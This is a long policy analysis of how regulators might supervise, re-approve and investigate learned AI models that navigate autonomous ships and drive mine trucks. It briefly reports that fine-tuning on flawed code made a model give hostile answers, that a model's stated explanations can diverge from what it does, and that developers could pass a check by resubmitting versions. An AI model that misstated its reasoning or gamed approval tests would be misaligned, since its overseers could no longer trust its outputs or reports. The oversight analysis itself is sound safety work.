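A remote operator dodging a boat in a canal mostly needs quick reactions and skill with a joystick, but one deciding which of several ships should give way in a strait needs to know the COLREGs and how other crews usually behave.

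Supervising several ships is a further problem because attention to one takes attention away from the others. In *Proposed method for analysis of eye tracking data from unmanned ship operation*, Høstmark, Strømmen and colleagues (2023) recorded where eight experienced navigators looked while supervising three unmanned cargo ships crossing the Oslo fjord in a 12-minute simulation. At one point, a leisure craft that was visible on the map but not on camera came onto a collision course with one of the ships. Five of the six participants with usable data fixed their gaze closely on those two vessels. Later in the same recording, another of the ships failed to slow down and hit a dock at 10 knots.

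The researchers raise the possibility of tunnel vision. In the scenario, an operator absorbed in the first problem could miss the second. Their method can't show how often this would cause an accident, because the participants were watching a recording and could only describe what they would have done.

The chance of two problems at once grows quickly with the number of ships. Suppose each ship needs the operator for ten minutes about once every five hours (invented figures), and that these events are independent. While the operator is busy with one of n ships, the probability that at least one of the others needs help is

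1 − e^(−(n − 1)/30).

That is about 6% with three ships and 26% with ten. A shared model makes this worse because the events will not be independent. If unusual lights on a fishing fleet confuse the model on one ship, they will probably confuse it on the next ship to pass, perhaps a few minutes later. Ships under one operator should therefore not all be near the same hazard at once, or a second operator should be on call.

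Owners want each operator to supervise several ships to save money, but most of the savings may come from the ship's design. A student thesis, *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, cites research suggesting that crew savings alone would not justify autonomous ships, and that the economic case comes from designing the ship for cargo instead of people. If that is right, an owner could pay for one operator per ship and still save money.

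### Errors that raise no alert

Cheng and colleagues distinguish between a system that detects when it can't handle a situation and one that doesn't. The first can request a takeover, but with the second, the operator has to find the problem without help. Learned models make the second case more common, because they can give a wrong output with high confidence while every sensor reading is normal.

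A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let a be the share of the model's errors that trigger an alert, m₁ the chance that the operator misses an error with an alert, and m₂ the chance of missing one without. The share of errors that nobody catches is

a·m₁ + (1 − a)·m₂.

Suppose the operator misses m₁ = 5% of the errors that trigger alerts and m₂ = 50% of the silent ones; these figures are again invented. If a conventional system makes 100 errors and 90% trigger alerts, the operator misses 9.5 of them. If a learned model makes only 50 errors but half are silent, the operator misses almost 14. The ship is less safe with the learned model, even though the model makes half as many errors. The flag state therefore needs applicants to report the share of the model's errors that are silent as well as its error rate.

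Lowering the alarm threshold would turn some silent errors into alerts, but it would also produce more false alarms. The monitor that Christensen and colleagues tested would already be tiring for an operator supervising one ship and unmanageable for one supervising three. Under the Code, the alert system should keep alerts to a minimum, especially high-priority ones. This is sensible for equipment faults, but for a learned model it conflicts with the operator's need to hear about anything odd. The flag state will have to decide how many false alarms an operator can tolerate.

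Christensen and colleagues intend their ferry model's cautious manoeuvre to give the operator time to respond, and they hope it will eventually let one person supervise several vessels. But the manoeuvre starts only after an alert, so it does not help with errors that trigger no alert.

### Do explanations help?

A general-purpose model can explain itself in ordinary language, which looks like a big advantage for supervision. Wróbel and colleagues' survey of captains gives some reason to want this. In their most stressful emergencies, the captains rated the junior officer's handover as fully effective in 27 of 37 cases, but the bridge alarms in only 18. In 11 cases the alarms didn't help at all. An officer can say "the ferry has just turned towards us and isn't answering the radio", which no standard alarm conveys but a language model perhaps could.

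Experiments on showing operators a system's reasoning have had mixed results. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024), 34 navigators interpreted information from an autonomous collision-avoidance system. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a thesis that includes this experiment, reports that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not workload, and recommends giving operators insight into the system's reasoning.

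An Australian defence review by DST Group is less encouraging. Across five earlier studies, showing operators more of a system's reasoning didn't seem to affect response time or workload, and the findings on trust were inconsistent. Only one study measured situation awareness, which improved when operators saw the system's reasoning and predicted outcomes, but not when the display also included uncertainty. That is awkward for a regulator, who would particularly want operators to see a learned model's uncertainty.

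The other danger is misplaced trust, because people learn to follow an aid that is nearly always right, even when it is wrong. In *When Transparency Fails*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022) tried to counter this in a simulated collision-avoidance task by sometimes showing a confidence measure beside the aid's recommendation. As the title indicates, this did not reliably solve the problem. Their confidence measure was also linked to the actual difficulty of each trial, which no one can guarantee for a learned model. For example, the model that mistook the trawlers for pleasure craft would have displayed high confidence.

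None of these experiments used a general-purpose model that writes its own explanations. Such a model's stated reasons may not match what it does. A remote operator who read the Alpamayo driving models' stated plans to stop for a pedestrian would have had good reason to relax, but most of the paths the models planned included too little braking.

Operators would probably gain more from information they can check than from a written explanation. A ship's display could mark each detected boat with the model's label and show the planned course and the time of the next turn. An officer who saw twelve slow boats in open water at night, all labelled "pleasure craft", might well become suspicious. The sentence "Course is clear astern of the pleasure craft" would give the officer less to check, because it leaves out how many boats there are and how they are moving.

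Flag states could test this before approving a display. Operators would supervise the same encounters with a correct explanation, with a wrong one and with none. If they catch fewer errors with the wrong explanation than with none, the explanations do harm when the model is mistaken, and the applicant would have to show that their benefit at other times outweighs the harm.

### Judging the ship by its track

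A good reply to much of this is that a supervisor doesn't need to understand the model. A captain can't read a junior officer's mind either, but can see that the ship is heading for a shoal. The expert captains in Japan's approval tests also judge planners only by how the ship moves. A ship moves slowly, and its track is public and easy to compare with the chart and the radar, so a supervisor can recognize a dangerous course without knowing how the model produced it.

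Remote supervision works well when the model takes a wrong action. If the model turns to port in a head-on meeting, an experienced operator will notice within a minute or so, and an independent override will stop the turn. This is a strong argument for allowing a learned model to navigate under supervision in open water when the operator has only one ship to watch.

Errors of omission are harder to spot, because a ship that has failed to detect another vessel holds the same steady course as one that has detected it but is not due to turn for another three minutes. If the right moment to turn in the head-on meeting above is at four miles, an operator who allows another mile before concluding that something is wrong has two and a half minutes left before the ships are two miles apart. That is less than the captains' average takeover time.

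The system can remove much of this ambiguity by announcing its manoeuvres early. If it has to declare at six miles that it will turn at four, a missing declaration alerts the operator five minutes sooner. A simple program can check for the declaration and compare it with the radar tracks, without access to the model's reasoning. The Code already calls for the navigation system to make its analysis accessible "as necessary", so a flag state could require these declarations without new rules.

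Judging a track also takes seamanship, which operators may lose. In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe expects that operators overseeing several ships on long ocean crossings will rarely have to intervene and will gradually lose their skills and "ship sense". The Code may make this worse, because a flag state can count remote work as sea service when an operator renews a certificate. An operator could then stay qualified for years while hardly ever steering a ship. Regular simulator sessions and occasional periods at sea would help.

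Companies can test whether their operators catch enough of the model's errors. During ordinary watches, a centre could occasionally replace the live picture from one ship with a simulation in which the model makes a silent error, while a colleague supervises the real ship. To be 95% confident that operators miss fewer than 10% of such errors, the centre needs 29 tests in a row without a miss, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. This is far more practical than waiting for 300 accident-free ship-years. The tests should use mistakes the model has actually made, and operators shouldn't know when to expect one. Some tests should take place at the end of a long watch, with as many ships as the company wants each operator to supervise, because operators may miss more errors when they are tired or watching several ships.

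## Does an approval survive when the model is retrained or replaced?

An autonomous ship can keep its certificate after its software changes. Under the MASS Code, a certificate lapses if the ship misses a survey, if the certificate isn't endorsed as required or if the ship changes flag. The list doesn't include software changes. But a test result describes only the version tested, so when a developer retrains the model, the flag state has to decide how much of the evidence behind the certificate still counts.

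### What a failure-free record can show

The calculation used earlier for accident-free ship-years also works for hours of operation. If serious failures happen at a constant rate of λ per hour and none occurs in n hours, the highest rate still consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, is

λ ≈ 3/n.

To show fewer than one failure in 100,000 hours, an operator therefore needs about 300,000 hours without a failure. Ten ships running constantly would take about 3.4 years to reach that total. If one failure occurs, the operator needs about 474,000 hours, or 5.4 years. The target isn't very strict, since a ship that just met it would have a serious failure about every 11 years.

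The calculation holds only if the software stays the same throughout and the test conditions represent those in service. Three years of crossings in open water, for example, are poor evidence of how the software will perform in a harbour in winter. Someone also has to notice the failures, and a ship that passes close to a wooden boat it never detected may leave no record of the near miss.

Quarterly retraining violates the first assumption. Ten ships accumulate 21,900 hours in three months, so their operator can show, at best, that any one version fails less than once in 7,300 hours. To show a rate below one failure in 100,000 hours before the next retraining, the operator would need 137 ships running the same version without a failure.

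Large mining fleets could collect the hours much faster. If 1,700 trucks each worked 16 hours a day on one version, they would reach about 300,000 hours in 11 days. But a dangerous version would already be in every truck, and a clean record at 30 mines might not hold at the next one.

Simulation can supply hours even faster. A thousand simulated ships running in parallel at normal speed need 12.5 days to reach 300,000 hours. Simulation is especially useful after an update because testers can put the old and new versions through identical encounters. Its limits are easiest to see if the true failure rate is split in two:

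λ = λ(causes in the simulator) + λ(causes missing from it).

Simulated hours reduce uncertainty only about the first part. Japan's fast simulator for ship planners assumes perfect sensor data, so a million hours in it would not reveal that a camera model misses wooden boats. This supports the MASS Code's position that simulation should not replace full-scale testing. The Code also calls for remote operators to take part in validation in real scenarios before certification, but it does not specify whether they should do so again after an update.

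Regulators of other critical software have long considered how engineers wrote the software as well as how it performed in tests. A report on the website of ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, calls it "widely accepted" that a safety assessment can't rely only on verifying and testing the finished code, because the quality of the specification, design and coding also matters. A learned model has no code that sets out its decisions, so its safety case depends more on test results, which may no longer hold after the model is retrained.

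### How retraining differs from editing code

If an engineer changes a distance threshold in the ship planner by Patil and colleagues, they can search the program to find every place that uses it, then repeat the tests that involve those places. The old docking results still count if the docking code never uses the threshold.

Training a neural network works differently. Each training step adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce its error on some example x′. The same weights also process every other input. For a small step of size η, the output f for a different input x changes by approximately

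Δf(x) ≈ −η ∇f(x) · ∇L(x′),

where L is the error on the training example and ∇ measures how sensitive each quantity is to each weight. The change is zero only if the two sets of sensitivities are perpendicular, which they seldom are exactly. A new picture of a dusty pickup can therefore slightly alter the response to a water cart on a clear day.

Most side effects of retraining are harmless, and many are useful because the model needs to generalize beyond its training examples. But a regulator has no way to search for a complete list of the situations affected. Some developers retrain only a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged. This makes an update easier to reverse, but the add-on can still affect the model's response to any image.

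### Experiments on updated models

A better overall score can hide new errors. Suppose a camera model misses 50 boats in 1,000 test scenes and the retrained version misses 40. The new version may have corrected ten misses and added none, or corrected 30 and added 20. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021) call such new errors "negative flips" and report them among image classifiers even when the new model was more accurate overall. A surveyor should therefore ask for a list of the scenes that the old version handled correctly and the new one doesn't.

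Retraining can make a model seriously less safe, as with ReCogDrive, a driving model that reacted less to a stationary car as its benchmark score rose. But a rule that discouraged all retraining would also have blocked the brief extra training that greatly improved ReCogDrive's reactions to hazards.

Suppliers' updates to general-purpose models can have similar effects. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. Accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, though the June version did better on some other tasks. The share of generated programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code.

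The formatting problem would matter on a ship. The Norwegian research ferry held position whenever its model gave an invalid answer. If a new version put extra marks around otherwise sensible answers, and the software rejected them, the ferry would stop every time it queried the model. Stopping is safe in a quiet harbour but could be dangerous in a shipping lane.

Fine-tuning, which means further training on a narrow set of examples, can also change a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to those examples. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The training data were deliberately bad, so the figure does not estimate the effect of ordinary retraining, but the result shows that a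 test limited to the subject of the retraining can miss a large change.

### What the ship rules require after a change

The broadest of the MASS Code's several provisions on change calls for re-evaluating the concept of operations (ConOps) whenever the ship's hardware, software, operation or management changes. That covers any retraining, but the Code doesn't specify who should do the re-evaluation or whether the flag state should see it.

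Stronger measures apply to a narrower set of changes. An additional survey should follow a "major" modification, which may include an update that could affect the "compatibility, security and stability" of a software system. Those words cover an update that crashes a computer or exposes it to hackers. A retrained model that runs without errors but fails to detect more fishing boats than the previous version is still compatible and secure, and whether it is "stable" depends on how the flag state interprets the word.

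The Code also calls for repeating the relevant part of the risk assessment if a change in assumptions, systems or equipment changes the ConOps. Retraining doesn't change a ConOps that states only that "software keeps the navigational watch", but almost any retraining changes one that gives the model's version and its tested miss rate for each type of vessel. A flag state can therefore control how often it receives a new risk assessment by setting, at the first approval, how much detail the ConOps must contain.

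IACS's *Computer-based systems* (2023), known as UR E22, gives classification societies more practical rules for new ships contracted since July 2024. Individual societies put it into their own rulebooks, as Poland's PRS has done. Before changing a system, the responsible company must analyse the likely impact and decide which tests and approvals the change needs. It must be able to return to the previous version. After installation, it must check on board that the change had its intended effect and run a regression test to check that the change harmed nothing else.

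The regression test is the right check for a learned model, but under UR E22 the impact analysis determines how much testing to do. That works if an engineer can predict which functions a change will affect. When a model is retrained, the engineer usually can't rule out any function, so the company should repeat the whole test set.

Classification societies generally check change records at the annual survey. If a model is retrained quarterly, several versions could enter and leave service before a surveyor sees the records. A society can require approval in advance, but under UR E22 whether it does so depends on the impact analysis, which the company itself carries out.

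The second gap is scope. UR E22 excludes systems that statutory rules cover, such as the navigation equipment SOLAS requires, and an autonomous navigation system could arguably be either included or excluded. UR E22 also applies little scrutiny to systems whose failure couldn't lead to danger. IACS gives closed-circuit television as an example of this lowest category and puts steering control in the highest. A learned camera lookout should not be placed in the lowest category just because it uses similar cameras, and IACS requires the category to reflect the particular ship. The MASS Code lists UR E22 among the standards a submitter may use, so a flag state could settle whether it applies by asking for it.

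Individual certificates can add their own conditions. An ABS certificate for a ship automation system, for example, requires ABS to review any modification that might significantly affect cyber resilience. A similar condition for detection performance would be easy to write.

### Mines, road vehicles and medical devices

Under Western Australia's mining code, the mine or the system builder approves a change before it is made, then tests and logs it. The Department of Mines and Petroleum adds that authority levels should ensure changes don't increase risk "due to modified performance". That wording suits a learned model better than the MASS Code's "compatibility, security and stability", because it concerns what the truck does. The mine must also retrain and reassess affected workers when equipment changes. This could matter a lot after a model update, since workers may have learned to expect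 trucks to stop at a certain distance.

Mines don't have to tell the regulator about most of these changes. State rules require a mine to notify the regulator when it introduces driverless equipment or "substantially" changes it. A new base model would probably count as a substantial change, but a mine could easily argue that routine retraining does not.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) covers software updates for road vehicles. It doesn't apply to ships or to haul trucks built only for mines, but its definitions are worth copying. It defines software as "digital data and instruction", so a model's weights count as software even though nobody wrote them as code. Its definition of an update includes a change to configuration parameters.

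Under Regulation No. 156, an authority first checks the manufacturer's process for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The manufacturer must be able to identify every version, using data such as a hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing a single weight in the model will almost certainly change the hash, so a surveyor could compare hashes to check in seconds whether the model on board is the approved version. This would not work for a model that runs on its supplier's computers, because the surveyor would have no file to check.

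For each update, the manufacturer considers whether the approval documents need changing, whether the old test results still cover the vehicle and whether any changed function affects the approval. The question about test results is the right one to ask about a retrained model. On a strict reading, the old results will almost never cover it, but the manufacturer makes the first judgement.

Fleets may also have several approved versions at once. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) describes a plan to let manufacturers seek separate approvals for the software in new vehicles and in those already registered, while avoiding duplicate tests where possible. Ship regulators will face this too, because older ships may lack the computers to run the newest model.

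The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone furthest in planning for change. In 2022 Congress authorised it to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device, and the FDA's 2024 guidance applies the idea to AI. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, the data and tests it will use for each, and the risks. If a later version stays within the plan and passes the tests, the manufacturer can release it without another application. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

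Suppose the device finds signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from more hospitals, as long as the miss rate doesn't rise for any make of scanner. It would not allow the manufacturer to make the device detect tumours as well. The FDA can therefore examine the method once instead of every version, but it has to trust the manufacturer to apply the tests honestly.

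### Three changes to the same ship or truck

The table applies these rules to three events. In the first, the model gets a quarterly retraining on new data for the same task. In the second, the supplier replaces the underlying general-purpose model. In the third, the weights stay the same, but an engineer changes one sentence of the model's instructions from "hold position when uncertain" to "hold position when a collision is likely". The entries are judgements about probable readings of the rules, and the road and medical columns imagine equivalent changes to a car and a medical device.

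| Event | MASS Code | UR E22 | Western Australian mines | UN Regulation No. 156 | US device plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly retraining | ConOps re-evaluated; extra survey only if "major" | Impact analysis and regression test; surveyor may see records a year later | Mine approves, tests and logs; regulator probably not told | Manufacturer assesses; authority involved if approval is affected | No new application if within the plan |
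| New base model | Extra survey likely | Same steps; prior approval likely | Same steps; notification likely | Authority probably involved | New application likely |
| Rewritten instruction | ConOps probably re-evaluated; survey unlikely | Same steps, if the sentence counts as a parameter | Same steps, if it counts as a setting | An update, if it counts as software or a parameter | Depends on whether the plan covers it |

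Under all five sets of rules, an outside authority would probably learn of a new base model as long as somebody tells the operator about it, which depends on the supplier's duty to give notice. UR E22 helps by naming new versions of acquired software as an example of a change the company must manage.

A company would usually review quarterly retraining internally, but whether an outside body also reviewed it would depend on how the company described it. If the company called it "maintenance", the flag state might not review it for a year.

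The rewritten instruction is the easiest change to miss, because it involves no training and an engineer could make it in a minute. Yet the new sentence removes a reason to stop, since a model may be uncertain what an object is without estimating that a collision is likely. Even changes that preserve an instruction's meaning can affect performance. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports that changing only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and separators, shifted a Llama 2 model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. Newer models are probably less sensitive, but a developer would have to test that for the model in question.

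Regulators could close this gap by defining the approved version as the weights, the written instructions, the settings and the software that turns the model's output into commands. A change to any of them would create a new version with its own hash and test record.

### Freeze the model or install the fix?

The simplest policy is to approve one version and forbid changes, as EASA does for models in aircraft. The test evidence then stays valid as long as conditions stay the same, but any faults the operator discovers after approval remain in the model.

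Imagine that 50 ships share a model that misreads the lamps on some fishing boats, and that this causes 0.02 serious accidents per ship-year. The developer has a retrained version that fixes the fault. (All the numbers here are invented.) If a full review takes three months, the expected cost of waiting is

0.02 × 50 × 0.25 = 0.25 accidents.

Installing the new version at once is also risky. Say there is a 10% chance that it contains a new fault that causes 0.2 accidents per ship-year, and that the operator needs three months to notice. The expected cost is then

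0.10 × 0.2 × 50 × 0.25 = 0.25 accidents.

Waiting and rushing would lead to the same number of deaths if 10% of updates introduced such a fault. Waiting would save lives overall only if the percentage were higher. A sensible choice depends on an estimate of that percentage, so flag states should require developers to record how many of their past updates caused new faults.

Often the operator can do better than either by keeping the old model and either routing the ships around the fishing grounds or making the simple safe controller keep a full mile from every small boat. This reduces the known danger without introducing an unknown one, and gives reviewers as much time as they need. Freezing the model makes most sense when the operator can tighten other limits like these. That is easier at a mine than on a ship, because the mine operator can lower the speed limit or close a road.

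Security fixes need separate treatment because an attacker may exploit a flaw within days. Developers should keep the model's weights in a separate file from the communications and operating software. An engineer could then repair the communications software and check the file's hash to confirm that the weights are unchanged. A short test on board would still be necessary, because a repair that changes timing or image processing can affect how the model behaves.

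A new model can first run in "shadow mode", where it receives live sensor data but can't control the ship. One ship provides only 720 hours in a month, so even if the model never fails in that time, the 3/n rule only supports a claim that it fails less than once every 240 hours. The disagreements between the new model and the current one are more useful, because there may be hundreds of them and an experienced officer can judge each one. Shadow mode can't show what would have happened after the new model made a different turn, so the next step should be a supervised trial on one ship before the rest of the fleet gets the update.

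### A change plan for ships

The FDA's approach looks like the best one to copy for routine retraining. The MASS Code already lets a flag state attach operating conditions to an approval, and a change plan could be one of them. The plan might allow retraining on new images from the approved area if the task, commands and operational design domain stay the same. A new base model, a wider domain or a change to the runtime monitor would need a separate review.

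The plan needs numbers that a surveyor can check. Suppose the approved model misses 1% of small wooden boats. On 1,000 independent test images, it would miss about 10, and a retrained version that misses 2% would miss about 20. A rule that rejects any version with 16 or more misses would reject a version as good as the approved one about 5% of the time and the worse version about 84% of the time. The developer needs a test set of this size for each type of vessel that matters, which is expensive but far cheaper than 300,000 hours at sea.

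The plan must also limit how often the developer can try. A version that misses 2% of boats still has a 16% chance of passing. If the developer submits five equally bad versions, each tested on fresh images, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 58%.

Reusing the same images also means the developer can gradually tune the model to them. The flag state or classification society should therefore hold the images, count the attempts and replace some of the images each year.

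Every new version should also be compared with the one the flag state originally approved. If the plan allowed the share of boats missed to rise by half a percentage point with each quarterly version, that share could go from 1% to 3% within a year without any version failing a check.

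## What have accidents shown, and would incident reporting reveal a learned model's faults?

Tests before an update will miss some faults, so regulators also need accident reports to find the ones that reach ships and trucks. Investigators have traced most accidents involving driverless mine machines to maps, road surfaces, procedures or lost communications. Hardly any published reports describe a system that misread the scene. Such errors may be rare, or people may seldom notice and record them.

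### Mine accidents since 2014

The best-known accident happened during a night shift in 2014 at Jimblebar, a BHP iron ore mine in Western Australia. A controller directed a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection, according to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground. A water cart was coming the other way, and its driver realised too late where the truck was going. The truck detected the cart but was travelling at about 40 km/h and couldn't stop in time. The cart's driver had minor injuries from the collision.

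WorkSafe WA attributes the collision partly to inadequate procedures for planning and assigning roads in the control system. The water cart had equipment for monitoring the truck's path, but the driver was not fully aware of that path. The collision is an example of the "virtual intersection" hazard, which the state's code of practice has listed since 2015. A better obstacle detector might not have prevented the crash, because by the formula in the state's traffic code, a truck at that speed needs about 19 metres to stop on a flat, dry road even if it reacts in half a second.

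Two collisions in early 2019 involved only driverless trucks and injured nobody. On 11 February, a slow-moving truck hit a parked one at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine. Mining.com's *Not so autonomous* reports a suspected loss of the wi-fi that connects the trucks to the control system. Fortescue's chief executive said the collision "was not the result of any failure of the autonomous system", according to CIO. If lost wi-fi was the cause, his statement defines the system too narrowly, because a truck that can hit a parked vehicle when its connection drops has a design problem.

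Mining Magazine's *Autonomous trucks collide at Jimblebar* says the other collision happened at about 11pm on 16 March. Heavy rain had made the road slick, and one truck slid into the other. The loaded truck was travelling at 27 km/h and the empty one at 14 km/h. Mining Technology notes that the 2015 code covered rain only in general advice on suspending operations in bad weather. The state's 2026 traffic code warns about overwatered roads, but it is hard to link that warning to this accident.

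The best public investigation is NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019), which describes an accident on 27 May 2019 at Wilpinjong, a coal mine in New South Wales. A trainee was controlling three dozers from a trailer, supervised by an experienced operator. An excavator operator returned from a meal break believing all three dozers had moved to the southern end of the site. The excavator operator then worked south behind a bank of loose earth that separated the excavator from the dozers, until the bank ended.

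A dozer then reversed into the excavator while the trainee was dealing with a fault on another machine. The dozer pushed the 120-tonne excavator about 1.5 metres sideways and kept hitting it while driving toward its programmed coordinates. After about 14 seconds, the control system detected that the dozer's tracks were slipping and stopped it. The excavator operator was unhurt but needed help to get out.

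The excavator's position never appeared on the dozer operator's display because the excavator lacked the dozers' positioning system and a damaged sensor had disabled its other tracking unit. The mine had identified collision avoidance equipment as a possible safeguard in its risk assessment, but had decided that it was not reasonably practicable.

After the accident, the mine installed a system that stops any dozer within 20 metres of the excavator. Workers now carry devices that can stop every dozer within 400 metres. The mine also stopped relying on earth banks inside the area, according to the NSW Resources Regulator. The electronic system that replaced the banks uses satellite positions, so it is much easier to test than a camera model would be, but an inspector can no longer check the separation just by looking for a bank.

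In two other cases, trucks that had stopped began moving again while people were nearby. *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) from DMIRS, then Western Australia's mining regulator, describes two driverless trucks that stopped after a communications trailer failed. Staff thought the trucks had lost contact and sent two workers to drive them away. The trucks were still connected, but had stopped because the system was keeping a safety zone around nearby vehicles that had lost contact.

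When staff deactivated the last of these vehicles, the safety zone disappeared and the trucks resumed their previous command. The trucks sounded their horns and drove forward as the workers were about to board. One worker climbed into a cab and took control, and the other got out of the way. DMIRS lists among the causes confusion about the trucks' operating modes and the trucks' failure to detect a person about to board. It calls on mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck and to make those states recognisable on the ground.

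In August 2023, an excavator operator at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland left the cab after communications failed. Communications came back while the operator was returning to the cab, and a driverless truck reversed into the excavator. Queensland's chief inspector of coal mines told Australia's Mining Monthly (*Implications of an autonomous truck incident*) that the equipment had no defects. The inspectorate advised mines to review how they restart after a communications outage. Western Australia had published its report on a similar hazard more than two years earlier.

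Some accidents may never get a public report. At Escondida, a copper mine in Chile, the union complained in 2025 about two accidents involving driverless trucks, less than a month after BHP announced that it had finished automating 33 trucks. BHP replied that a collision with a mechanical shovel had put nobody in danger and that it was investigating internally, according to *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents*, by Cambero, Siniawski and colleagues.

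British Columbia, by contrast, publishes a weekly list of reportable mine incidents, including minor ones. The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2025) records that five empty driverless trucks slid into the oncoming lane in the week of 22 to 28 December 2025. One slid about 123 metres. If that truck was doing 50 km/h on a flat road, the average friction factor was only about 0.08, which suggests ice, but the truck was going too fast for the surface. When a truck takes its speed limit from a map, an investigator can look up the limit and find out who set it. If a learned model had chosen the speed, there would be no such entry to look up.

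### Collisions with uncrewed vessels

The public record at sea is much thinner. Riviera (2025) reports that the crew transfer vessel *Iceni Legend* collided with the uncrewed survey vessel *X-18* in a wind farm off the east coast of England on 19 September 2025. XOcean operated *X-18* as part of a fleet of 31. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) opened an investigation but does not seem to have published a final report yet, so there is no official cause or rule change to learn from.

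CHIRP, which collects confidential safety reports, describes what may be the same accident in *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel*. The crewed boat was heading into bright sunlight reflected off the water, and its crew didn't see the low uncrewed vessel, which sank immediately after the collision. CHIRP considers this failure to detect the vessel the main cause and suggests that the crew relied too much on looking out of the window. It advises regulators to consider mandatory tracking for uncrewed vessels, and to collect and share incident data.

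CHIRP's analysis covers glare, radar and time pressure on the crewed boat, but not what the uncrewed vessel's sensors detected or whether anyone ashore tried to move it. An investigator looking into a learned model would need that information, since both vessels have a duty to avoid a collision.

CHIRP's *Near miss between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a large number of yachts* describes an incident that did not require any malfunction. Sailing boats entering a harbour surrounded an uncrewed vessel and its support boat, leaving neither with room to manoeuvre safely.

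### Are driverless trucks safer than crewed ones?

The available figures mostly favour driverless trucks, but they are weak evidence. The University of Queensland's *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024) cites an analysis of all haul truck incidents at the Jimblebar mine, driverless and crewed. The incident rate fell by more than 90% over the four years in which the mine introduced driverless trucks. Taking drivers out of trucks also means that fewer people are present when something goes wrong. But the Jimblebar figure is a before-and-after comparison at one mine, which will have changed its roads, training and traffic rules along with the trucks.

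*From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (2022), a Curtin University study, compared 998 safety incidents involving driverless and crewed trucks at a Western Australian mine that began operating in 2013. One mine's internal records can evidently contain far more incidents than a regulator publishes. Research on such records started late. *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), a thesis from the same university, describes itself as the first of its kind, and it appeared 12 years after Komatsu began selling driverless haulage.

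After the Christmas Creek collision, Fortescue said that its driverless trucks had "safely travelled" more than 24.7 million kilometres since 2012. Even if that had been the only collision, the true rate could have been as high as one per 5.2 million kilometres, at 95% confidence. But Fortescue's statement doesn't include the number of collisions, and a useful comparison would also need figures for crewed trucks on the same roads.

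British Columbia's incident lists give counts but not distances driven. In the December week with five driverless slides, two crewed trucks also slid. If driverless trucks did three quarters of the driving (an invented share) and both types slid at the same rate, we would expect 5.25 of the seven slides to involve driverless trucks. The counts alone therefore don't show that either type is more dangerous.

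The categories also change. The December 2025 lists had an "Autonomous" category, but in the week ending 2 February 2025 the Government of British Columbia put all four incidents involving driverless trucks under "Unexpected Movement", so anyone searching for "Autonomous" would have missed them.

### Who has to report what?

Reporting duties depend on what happened and where, and the table summarises the main ones. The entry for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for road vehicles, is based on the June 2025 version of its order.

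| Sector | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australian mines | Death, serious injury or illness, or a dangerous incident | WorkSafe WA | Immediately |
| British Columbia mines | Listed incidents, including equipment out of control | Inspector, safety committee and local union | 4 hours by word of mouth for some; 16 hours in writing; investigation report in 60 days |
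| US mines | Listed accidents, such as deaths and life-threatening injuries | Mine Safety and Health Administration | 15 minutes |
| Ships under SOLAS | An accident or defect that affects the ship's safety | Flag state or the body that certified the ship | Earliest opportunity |
| Ships under UK accident rules | Marine accidents | MAIB | As soon as practicable |
| US roads | Crashes involving automated driving, above a threshold of injury or damage | NHTSA | 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for others |
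| California AI developers | "Critical safety incidents" | State emergency office | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York AI developers, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | State authorities | 72 hours |

Most of these duties apply only when there is harm or a serious risk of it, and a learned model can make many errors before that happens. British Columbia's lists come closest to covering such errors. The Government of British Columbia (2026) reports that in June 2026 a light vehicle entered the path of a loaded driverless truck at an intersection, and the truck stopped about three metres away. That report is valuable because it records that the truck stopped in time but with very little room to spare. If several mines reported similar stops, a regulator could ask whether a supplier's detector was reacting late.

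Even a well-designed incident report form works only if the company fills it in honestly. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Cruise had the logs and video, but NHTSA had to rely on Cruise's description until it obtained more information.

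The MASS Code adds duties to keep evidence but apparently no duty to report accidents. Under IMO's record-keeping provisions, logs should contain enough detail to "restore a complete record" of the ship's operations, including automated decisions. The ship should protect the data during an incident, and the flag state and accident investigators should be able to get the logs on request. Every autonomous ship should also carry a voyage data recorder, the equivalent of an aircraft's black box. SOLAS requires one on cargo ships only from 3,000 gross tonnage, so this is a gain for smaller ships.

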